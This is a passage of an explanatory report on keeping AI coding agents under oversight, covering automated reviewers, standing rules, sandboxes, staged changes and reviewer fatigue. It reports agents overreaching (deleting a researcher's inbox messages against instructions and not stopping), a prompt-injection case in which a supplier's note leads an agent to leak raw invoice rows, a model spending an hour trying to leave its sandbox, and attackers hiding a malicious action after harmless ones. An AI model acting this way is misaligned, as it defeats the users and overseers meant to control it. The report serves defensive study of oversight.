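Separating the reviewer from the agent helps to some extent. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI argue that an agent trained to finish its task is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle, while a separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer, so that the agent's reasoning doesn't influence the decision.

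A reviewer from another company might have different blind spots, but that would not help when both models lack the same information. Yang and colleagues gave the same vaguely authorised actions to nine models, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI. The setup that best separated acceptable from overreaching actions still missed 29 per cent of the overreaching ones and blocked 30 per cent of the acceptable ones. It remains to be tested whether using models from different companies reduces shared mistakes when the limits are clear.

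### High-stakes changes

Neither company recommends automated review as the only safeguard where a mistake could do serious harm. Anthropic still advises developers to review changes to important live systems themselves, even though it found that people catch few dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if developers review few enough actions to give each one proper attention, and know the system better than the paid testers knew theirs.

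Developers can combine automated and human review. Anthropic lets them write a rule that makes chosen commands require a person's approval even in auto mode. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches it off when the agent reviews colleagues' work for him, so that he can read each review before it goes out. Developers can also have the classifier review every shell command, including those that a standing rule would allow, though this adds a short wait each time.

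### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review for its coding agent Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox. The agent can read files, edit the project and run commands inside the sandbox without review. A second model reviews an action only when the agent asks to act outside the sandbox, for instance to access the network.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7, and the agent found a safer route after 4 of those refusals. A person therefore had to step in 3 times instead of 720. But nobody reviewed the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still damage the project's files.

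The Codex reviewer blocked 0.9 per cent of a sample of boundary requests that users had approved. This is only a rough estimate of its false block rate, because users approve nearly everything and some of their approvals were probably mistakes. In synthetic tests, the reviewer missed 9.7 per cent of overreaching actions. This isn't directly comparable with Claude Code's 17 per cent, which Anthropic measured on real cases. Anthropic's classifier missed a smaller share of synthetic ones.

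Codex gives its reviewer more to read. According to OpenAI, the reviewer receives tool results and the messages the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. It weighs how far the user authorised an action against how much harm it could do. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with the limits stated, the reviewer rated 30 overreaching, medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. These approvals partly reflect a policy choice, since a reviewer that blocked every poorly authorised action would have stopped them.

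The two products also limit repeated blocks differently. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten refusals among the last fifty reviews in the same turn. At a false block rate of 0.9 per cent, fifty reviews contain fewer than one false block on average, so independent false blocks would almost never reach ten, however long the task. But an agent that had every sixth request refused would stay under both limits indefinitely.

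OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox. It also advises against teaching the reviewer to approve a constant stream of routine requests. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI recommends that developers first adjust the sandbox and its standing rules so that those actions no longer reach the reviewer.

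## Decisions made once before the work

Automated review removes most interruptions, but a model still has to judge every risky action, and its mistakes add up as tasks get longer. People can also allow or forbid many actions with one decision before the agent starts.

In responses to a US government consultation on agent security, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause this fatigue or exploit it with harmless-looking summaries.

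One common proposal is graduated autonomy, in which people drop approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. But a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An agent that has taken 1,000 actions without causing harm could still plausibly have a true rate of harmful actions as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean about 30 harmful actions in a task of 10,000.

Developers already do some of their oversight before the work starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how they set limits on the agent and draft a plan with it. The table splits the limits into standing rules and sandboxes because different things enforce them.

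| Decision | What a person settles | What enforces it | What still grows with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | Whether a class of actions may run | Software that compares each action with the rule | Prompts for "ask" rules and for new kinds of action |
| Approved plan | The goal and the approach | Usually nothing | The plan itself, and departures from it |
| Sandbox | Which files and sites the agent can reach | The operating system | Requests to reach something new |

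### What makes a rule binding

A standing rule is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, and an agent can ignore a rule given only as an instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to.

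Many developers may rely on both kinds of limit. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5 per cent of practitioners said they set guardrails in advance through configuration or skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads when needed. Fewer, 30.8 per cent, said they review changes step by step. A setting that the software enforces still holds when the agent misreads its task, but a skill may not.

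The software also has to identify which actions a rule covers. Claude Code compares its rules with the text of a command, which suits developers. Most people, though, think in terms of spending money or deleting things. The paper on user-written rules describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a model to sort the tools into categories like these.

In a simulation with 120 tools, many of them deliberately difficult, a "never" rule failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced the misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent. Because the program stores each tool's label, a mislabelled tool can escape the rule every time the agent uses it.

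### An 18-action day under three designs

The paper's main experiment, in August 2026, avoided labelling errors by setting the categories by hand. It recruited people in the United States without software backgrounds, 113 of whom remained in the analysis. Each supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to taking a trip to the airport.

The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreaches, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Everyone saw the same descriptions, but the three groups had different ways of making decisions:

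- In the first group, people approved or refused all 18 actions.
- In the second, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreaches, to the person.
- In the third, people wrote four rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fitted none of these categories and ran automatically.

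| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreaches blocked | Time per person, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in every group, and all groups felt about equally in control.

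### Why people's own rules protected them less

People put off most of the decisions by setting 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreaches came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so people had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaches that ran.

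Choosing "ask" was often sensible, because three of the four categories contained both required actions and overreaches. A rule never to spend money would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport that the user needed. In the private information category, both actions were overreaches, so a "never" rule would have blocked no required action. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" there. They could not know in advance which actions would come up.

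It is harder to explain why these people approved each of the seven overreaches at a higher rate when the software did ask them.

| Overreach | Approved under approval of every action | Approved when a rule led to a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
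| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

Part of the gap comes from selection, because people who objected strongly to a category could forbid it and never see a prompt about it. But this effect is probably small. If the people who wrote rules had the same opinions as the first group, and would have refused everything they forbade and approved everything they allowed, they would have approved about 42 per cent of the remaining prompts, not 67 per cent.

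The number of prompts doesn't explain this well either, because the group with automated review saw about as many but approved only 46 per cent of the overreaches. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, so later prompts seemed like a formality. People also did not always follow their own earlier preferences. Before the day began, everyone had said how an assistant should handle some example actions. In 56 cases, an overreach matched an example the person had marked "never", but their rule for the category was "ask". They approved 24 of these.

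The experiment cannot isolate the cause, because the groups differed in who wrote the rules, when people made decisions, and which actions they saw. Assignment was also not fully random, since people recruited late all went into the standing rules group. The gap was 25.0 points among those recruited earlier, so the late additions did not create it, but only 16 of those earlier participants had standing rules. The money and messages were imaginary, and more than a third of the actions were overreaches, which is probably far more than in ordinary use.

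Standing rules cut the number of prompts by 39 per cent, but on such a short day the time needed to write them cancelled most of the time saved. The published times imply that people spent about 31 seconds writing rules and 98 seconds answering prompts. On a day with ten times as many similar actions, they would spend about 17 minutes and answer 109 prompts, compared with 24 minutes and 180 prompts for people who approved everything. Rules that mostly require asking therefore reduce the burden, but it still grows in proportion to the work.

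Setting a category of actions to "allow" or "never" removes its prompts, however long the task runs. To make such rules easier to write, the paper suggests narrowing them, for instance by allowing messages to one known recipient and asking about new ones. It also suggests that, before people choose "ask", the software show them which actions would need their approval.

### Permitted steps that produce a forbidden result

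Even a well-chosen rule usually judges one action at a time, and harmless-looking actions can add up to something the user has forbidden. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the company's auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor.

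A rule that allows email to the auditor would let this request through, and so would most people who saw only the request. The tool and recipient are acceptable, and the file name is ordinary. The reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the attachment to an earlier step and the user's original restriction.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information helps people make this connection. They recruited 80 volunteers and gave each 12 requests to approve or refuse, half of which were dangerous. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

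| What the prompt showed | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

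In the invoice case, the last kind of prompt showed the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor, but not whether this would break the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the plain log was 7.9 points, and the plausible range included zero. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 dangerous requests with either version.

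The better prompts took at least twice as long to answer as the short description, so using them at every step would add to the burden. The volunteers may also have been unusually alert because half the requests were dangerous. Even with the short description, they refused 45 per cent of the dangerous requests, while Anthropic's paid testers, who each saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, refused 13.6 per cent.

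The user's restriction was a decision made before the work, and software can enforce it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from. If the agent reads the raw invoices while writing a new file, the monitor treats the new file as derived from them. When the monitor blocked suspicious actions, two small models caused unauthorised effects in 13 of 240 runs with hostile instructions, down from 110. They completed 206 of 240 harmless runs, slightly fewer than the 214 before.

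The monitor made each check in a fraction of a second without calling a model, so the checks would add little computing time to a long task. False blocks might be a bigger problem. The monitor gives each file the restrictions of everything the agent read to write it, even if the agent copied nothing. As a task goes on, more files would inherit restrictions, and the monitor might block a growing share of harmless messages. The agents in this test could take at most 15 actions, so the results don't show how quickly that would happen.

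The monitor also needs a complete record of what each tool does. When part of the record was missing, blocking every uncertain action reduced the share of harmless runs that were completed to 76.7 per cent.

### One document to review

A plan is a natural place to write down the result a user wants, such as "summary totals only." In a coding tool's plan mode, the agent reads the existing code and proposes changes, which the developer can revise before any work begins.

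Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, according to Anthropic, probably in part because a plan gives them more to disagree with. For example, a plan might propose replacing an online shop's date-handling library everywhere at once, when the developer would rather start with the checkout page. A prompt to edit one file would not reveal this choice. The developer also reads the plan once, before the agent has done any work that a refusal would waste, instead of being interrupted repeatedly.

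However, people may approve a plan without reading it carefully. For *Waypoint* (2026), Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed ten software practitioners, nine of them from large companies. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them pass with little review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to check the result or could reverse it. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

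Felder and colleagues also cite an earlier system that required engineers to approve a plan before the agent wrote code. Engineers approved 82 per cent of its plans. An approval rate doesn't measure how carefully the engineers read the plans.

Plan review still takes little time for the amount of work it covers. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan, while answering the 62 prompts in the library example would take about 21 minutes. But the time saved depends on the plan staying short. If a task becomes ten times longer, its plan must either become longer or leave more out. Another practitioner would read at most one page before accepting a plan, so any further pages would go unread. That practitioner once skipped a section and lost 30 minutes during deployment as a result.

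Plans can also depend on unstated assumptions. One practitioner described a plan that relied on a connection the company's network did not permit. The restriction appeared only in another team's documentation, which the agent had not taken into account.

Felder and colleagues built a planning tool, also called Waypoint, to expose such gaps. It marks each important assumption as something the agent saw in the code, took from a named source, will test later or merely asserts. The developer can reject any assumption but doesn't have to confirm them all, because a long series of confirmations could lead to more automatic clicking. Technical details stay hidden unless the developer opens them.

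In a trial, 16 developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and one with the normal plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, they more often questioned what the software should do and how to verify it. They also reported feeling more in control, but spent longer on the review. That extra time is more useful than the same time spent on permission prompts if it prevents hours of work on the wrong thing. The trial covered only 16 people and two moderately sized features, so it can't show whether this would hold for a plan that covers a week of work.

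### When the work departs from the plan

Approving a plan does not, by itself, restrict what the agent does next. One of the practitioners had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some of them out.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured such departures in 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four different models. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, edit the code and test the repair. The researchers scored each run on whether it included every phase, kept them in order and added nothing else. An agent that found the code, edited it and stopped would have completed half the phases.

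Three of the four models tended to skip the test that reproduces the fault. On a harder set of problems, compliance with the plan fell by 13 per cent on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan loses influence as the agent's working memory fills with files and error messages. Repeating the plan every five steps improved every model's success rate, but only one model followed the plan more closely as a result.

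This is a problem for plan approval on long tasks, since the agent may depart from the plan most when nobody has checked on the agent for hours. But the plans in the study were general instructions that came with the software, not documents a user had approved for a particular job. The models were also fairly small or old by late 2026 standards. The study shows that writing a plan into an agent's instructions does not ensure that the agent follows it, but it does not measure how often current agents break plans their users have approved.

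Departing from a plan can also be the right decision. Two of the models regularly checked their repairs by running the project's existing tests, which the plan had not mentioned. The agent fixed some faults only when it had no plan, because with the standard plan it had kept trying to write a good test.

The user therefore needs a way to tell useful departures from harmful ones. If the agent asks about each departure, the number of questions grows with the length of the task. At an average of one departure per 100 steps, a task of 10,000 steps would bring 100 questions. If the agent decides which departures matter, the user depends on the same judgement that the plan was supposed to check.

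Waypoint handles part of this by attaching tests to the plan. Each phase ends with conditions that the agent must meet, such as a command and the result it should produce. The agent has to record evidence for each condition and give a reason if it overrides a failed test. A person still judges some conditions, such as whether a page looks right. These measures make departures from the plan easier to see, but most of them depend on the agent following its instructions, so they do not stop an agent that ignores those instructions.

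A plan may be more useful as information for whatever enforces the limits. Claude Code's automated reviewer made far fewer mistakes once each request stated its limits, and an approved plan could supply them, for instance by listing which files the agent may delete. The plan would have to be specific, because a reviewer that already mistakes "clean up the PR" for permission to overwrite shared history could misread a vague line in a plan the same way.

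### What the operating system can enforce

A sandbox limits what an agent can do without anyone having to interpret the user's wishes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the one the company added to Claude Code in October 2025. The agent can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved internet sites. The operating system applies these limits to every program the agent starts, so the agent can't escape them by hiding a command inside a script.

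The sandbox needs to limit both internet access and which files the agent can change. An agent with open internet access could send out the user's private login keys, and one that could change any file could alter the system to give itself internet access.

Anthropic reported that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. In February 2026, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland reported in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that agents in the sandbox of Cursor, a rival coding tool, stopped 40 per cent less often than agents outside it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted prompts among its employees and Cursor counted how often agents stopped. Neither company reported how much harm occurred with and without its sandbox.

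In the library example, a sandbox could remove 59 of the 62 prompts. The agent would edit files, run tests and record the change inside the sandbox. It would need outside access only to install the new library, upload the code and ask a colleague to merge it. A person would then see three requests, each to bring in outside code or send something out.

Even a large cut in approval requests is temporary if the remaining requests grow with the length of the task. An 84 per cent cut lets an agent work through about six times as many steps for the same number of requests. If the number of steps doubled every 3.6 months, requests would return to their original number in about nine and a half months, or in less than three months after a 40 per cent cut.

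But the remaining requests may grow more slowly than the steps. An agent that has permission to use a site doesn't need to ask again, so the number of requests depends on how many new permissions the work requires. An agent that runs the same tests 10,000 times may need none, while one that researches a different supplier every hour will keep asking. Neither company has published the number of permission prompts by task length, which would show how common each pattern is.

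An agent can still damage the project's files from inside the sandbox, and it has more opportunities to do so on a longer task. Reviewer fatigue doesn't weaken the sandbox's boundary, but a persistent agent has more time to look for a gap in it. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, spent an hour trying to get out.

### Upkeep and the pressure to widen the sandbox

Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new capability, and work that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Betts and colleagues found that even basic commands to build or test software often need unexpected privileges. Most of the requests that remained in Cursor were for internet access.

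These obstacles cause false blocks that cluster, because a missing permission stops the same command every time. In Cursor's early tests, agents often repeated a failed command without asking for the access it needed. Cursor changed the error messages to name the restriction that blocked the command and, in some cases, to suggest asking for more access. Agents then recovered better from failures and performed better in the company's tests, though Cursor published no recovery rate.

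The maintenance may also discourage people from using the sandbox. At the time of that report, a third of requests on supported systems ran inside it. Cursor was still introducing the feature, so this share doesn't show how many people had tried it and given up.

The quickest way to end a series of blocks is to widen the sandbox. Suppose an agent needs a library from a public site, and the developer allows the whole site. The tests then need a second site, and uploading the work requires a third. Each decision is reasonable and makes the next block less likely, but by the end of the week the agent can reach far more than anyone would have allowed at the start. A hasty approval also does more lasting damage here than at an ordinary prompt, where it permits only one command, because the site stays open until someone removes the permission.

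Allowing a site can also permit more than it appears to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends treating each approved site as a grant of everything the agent can do there. For example, a site that supplies code libraries may also accept uploads, so approving it for downloads could also let the agent leak files.

Developers can relieve some of this pressure with narrower permissions. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, a separate program handles its uploads to code-hosting services. This program checks that the agent sends work only to the intended branch, and the user's login details never enter the sandbox. The agent can finish the job without general access to the user's account. But somebody has to build and maintain a restricted route like this for each service, and that work makes people want to allow access to the whole site instead.

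A sandbox can hide problems as well as contain them, so an organisation that adds one to reduce approval prompts may lose some of its other oversight. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. Companies' security software cannot monitor activity inside it, so administrators have to retrieve logs afterwards instead of watching the agent live.

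Claude Code lets its users widen the boundary by granting exceptions, on the assumption that most of them can read a command. Anthropic argues that office workers shouldn't have to judge such requests, and that administrators should set limits for them that are always on. A fixed boundary adds no prompts however long the task runs, but when the work requires something outside the boundary, the agent has to find another way or leave that part unfinished.

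## A fixed amount of human review

Standing rules and sandboxes settle many actions in advance, but someone still has to judge the rest. Judging them one at a time takes more time as the task grows. Some designs instead fix the amount of review per task. A person can review the combined result once before it takes effect, or the system can limit how many actions it sends to the person during the task.

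### Working on a copy

Zhong and colleagues found that the harm was permanent in 40 per cent of the damage reports with a known outcome. They responded by building YoloFS, an "agent-native filesystem" that sits between the agent and the computer's files.

When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS stages the change, recording it separately and leaving the original alone. The agent sees its own version, so it can run tests as if the change were real. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and either applies the changes or throws them away. The agent cannot apply them itself.

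YoloFS also shows the agent what each command did, which the command's text may not reveal. After each command, it lists the affected files and saves a snapshot, so the agent can go back and try another way.

Finally, YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because a rollback can't undo the agent's having read a private login key. The user can make their answer a rule for that file, whichever command tries to open it. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

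Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code ran the harmful command in ten of them and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. One script, for example, copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The real files were intact in all 11 projects because nobody had applied the changes.

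A human reviewer would have to catch those three cases, but the test included no human reviewer. The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing folder would have been easy to spot, though it might not be in a list of 300 changed files.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying a file. Claude Code completed 99 per cent of them with YoloFS and 98 per cent without it, while the average number of times the user had to step in fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Most of that reduction came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS required no prompts. Codex, which relies on a sandbox, also averaged 0.4. A sandbox can therefore also keep prompts low, but staging lets the user reject damage to files the agent was allowed to change.

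### What nobody can take back

A filesystem can hold back only changes to files. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that payments and sent messages often can't be literally undone because their effects lie in systems the agent doesn't own. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any rollback. Rollback can also cause harm, since an agent that resumes from a point before it paid an invoice may pay it twice.

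Some of these actions can wait, and the *Cordon* system (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox until the task ends. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage summarises logs that contain a secret key and prepares a message to the team. As with the supplier invoices, the danger is that the summary may include the key. Cordon traces where the message's contents came from and releases it only if the user's policy allows.

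In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers wrote the workflows and built their own versions of the existing defences, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Software did the checking, so a person only has to review what the policy leaves to them.

An outbox works for a report or a notification, but not for a question to a supplier, because the agent needs the reply before it can continue. It also works badly for booking a flight, which may sell out while the payment waits. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts effects into those that software can hold back, those it can reverse afterwards and those that are final. The system prevents final actions from being released too early only if it has classified them correctly. Reversal is also often partial. A refund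 returns the money, but someone who has read a leaked salary list still knows the salaries after receiving a correction.

Staging thus reduces a long task to one review only when the agent can do most of the work without affecting anyone else. Refactoring a code library comes close to meeting that condition. An agent that negotiates with forty suppliers needs a human decision on each consequential message, so the number of decisions grows with the task.

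### How the final review grows

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes a commercial coding agent, Devin, that asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished change. The reviewer makes two decisions, however many steps the agent takes between them, but the second can involve checking a very large change.

The amount of work to review grows more slowly than the number of steps, because the reviewer sees only the net result. An agent may edit one file ten times and create and delete dozens of temporary files, and the reviewer will have only one combined change to read. But a task that produces ten times as much code gives the reviewer ten times as much to check. A reviewer with half an hour can spend six seconds on each line if 300 lines changed, but only 0.6 seconds if 3,000 did.

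Reviewers also don't spread their attention evenly. In an experiment on code review, *First Come First Served* (2022) found that developers had 64 per cent lower odds of finding a defect in the file shown last. At those odds, a reviewer who would find a defect half the time in an earlier file would find it about 26 per cent of the time in the last one. The effect depended on the defect, and it appeared for a mistake in handling an unusual case, which may take more effort to spot. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) also treats file order as a neglected influence on review quality.

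A late rejection can also waste a lot of work. If the agent made a bad choice at step 20 and the reviewer finds it after step 1,000, a snapshot can restore the files from step 19, but most of the later work may be useless. A reviewer who knows this has a reason to let a doubtful change through. Several smaller reviews would catch the mistake sooner, but then the number of reviews would again rise with the length of the task.

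### A reviewer who tires after C requests

The other approach is to ration the requests that reach a person while the agent works. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models a guard, a program that gives each action a risk score and passes those above a threshold to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of requests handled so far:

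r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests. Each further request lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 per cent. If C is 25, the reviewer would catch a dangerous action 100 per cent of the time at request 25, 60 per cent at request 45 and 20 per cent from request 65 on.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and varied the guard's threshold for escalating actions to a human. Dangerous actions run without review if the guard escalates too little, but if it escalates too much, they go to a reviewer who has stopped checking.

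| Capacity C | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, then, asking about fewer actions lets through 42 per cent of the dangerous ones instead of 57.

Turan assumed the decline and did not measure it. The drop in attention among Anthropic's paid testers supports the direction of the curve but not its shape, and those testers were far from perfect even at the start. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. The model also leaves out recovery, so reviewers are just as tired after a break as before it.

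The labels are uncertain too. One person, Turan, decided which actions counted as dangerous. As a check, Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Agreement among the three was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Any figure for "dangerous actions that pass" therefore depends on whose labels it uses, and real reviewers may disagree more or less than the simulated ones.

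Under the formula, even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous requests they see, so adding a request to the end of the queue never does harm. Harmless requests reduce safety only when they come before a dangerous one, because they tire the reviewer. If the riskiest requests came first, escalating everything would be no worse than escalating some. Permission prompts can't be sorted this way because they arrive in the order of the work, but a final review of staged changes can start with the riskiest. The files shown last, which reviewers tend to neglect, would then also be the least risky.

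An attacker could exploit the order in the opposite way, by placing one malicious action after many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a guard escalates 88 per cent of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalates 26 per cent keeps the reviewer fresh for about 100 harmless actions. This assumes that the more lenient guard still detects and escalates the malicious action, and an attacker who can disguise that action benefits from the leniency.

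### Earlier work on tired experts

The mechanism comes from research on learning to defer, and Turan does not claim it as original. In that research, a model decides for each case whether to answer itself or pass the case to a human expert. Most of the research assumes the expert is equally reliable all day.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, dropped this assumption. Their expert, again simulated, improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve as it handles more cases. Only cases passed to the expert add to the fatigue, so after the warm-up, each request makes later answers less reliable. The system learns when to ask while keeping the expert's workload between set limits, and on image classification it outperformed methods that ignore fatigue.

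*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that estimates an expert's current reliability from recent answers rather than from a preset curve, because people may recover after a break or have a bad hour for other reasons. The paper also cites measurements from 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning.

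Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears, so this decline meant more false alarms, not more missed cancers. A reviewer of an agent's actions who tired in the same way would refuse more acceptable actions as the morning went on. Fatigue seems instead to make these reviewers approve more actions they should refuse, probably because approving is the quickest way to get back to work. A fatigue curve measured in one profession may therefore predict the wrong kind of error in another.

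Adapting a system to a reviewer's recent accuracy is also hard in practice, because for most approved commands, nobody finds out whether the reviewer was right unless something breaks.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Rationing may help even when reviewers aren't tired, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Psychologists have studied this effect mainly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that in the first experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

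According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), people miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one, not because they become less able to see them. In some experiments, this happened only when people were told after each answer whether they had been right. Being told many times that they were correct to report nothing apparently teaches them to expect nothing. A developer who approves hundreds of commands and sees no harm gets much the same lesson.

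Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and an automated reviewer chooses which actions to escalate to a person. With the error rates Anthropic published for Claude Code (17 per cent misses, 0.4 per cent false blocks), it would escalate about five actions in 1,000, and roughly one in six of those would be dangerous. The person would then have more reason to look carefully at each request than if they reviewed all 1,000. But reading commands isn't the same as searching images, and nobody seems to have tested whether the effect carries over.

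### Planted test items

Another way to make threats less rare is to add fake ones. Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and notifies screeners immediately when they find one. Screeners whose monthly results are too low must retrain. The results are secret, so the public evidence comes mostly from laboratory studies.

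In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students search for rare letters among similar shapes, and planted extra targets along the way. Students found more of the real targets in all four experiments. In the last, the detection rate rose from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent, with hardly any false alarms. The gain didn't depend on telling people how they had done, so it seems to come from making targets feel more common.

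However, when students looked for two letters and the researchers planted only one of them, the students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often among the planted ones. If a company planted only dangerous deletions, its reviewers might therefore get no better at spotting a data leak.

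Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. These bursts also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

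Planted errors can also be used to measure the reviewer. They supply the known answers that adaptive systems need, and Mitchell and colleagues propose using them for overseers of agents. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the employer could call a break, move the person to other work or arrange training. The measurement is slow when requests are few. A reviewer who catches ten planted errors out of ten could still plausibly miss a quarter of such errors in the long run. Planted items also use up attention. If two of the ten escalations in a budget are planted, eight remain for real work.

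Mitchell and colleagues list many other measures. An employer could track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Reviewers could take turns supervising long tasks in shifts. Agents could finish a logical unit of work and present it for review as a batch. The person who approves the work should not gain from a quick approval, but this is hard to arrange when developers supervise their own agents.

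They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could turn into performance scores. People also adapt to being measured, so a reviewer who knows that the software times each decision may just wait before clicking. Mitchell and colleagues do not test these measures on people overseeing agents. Breaks, rotation and planted errors all have the advantage of not relying on tired people to notice that they are tired.

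### A task of 1,000 steps

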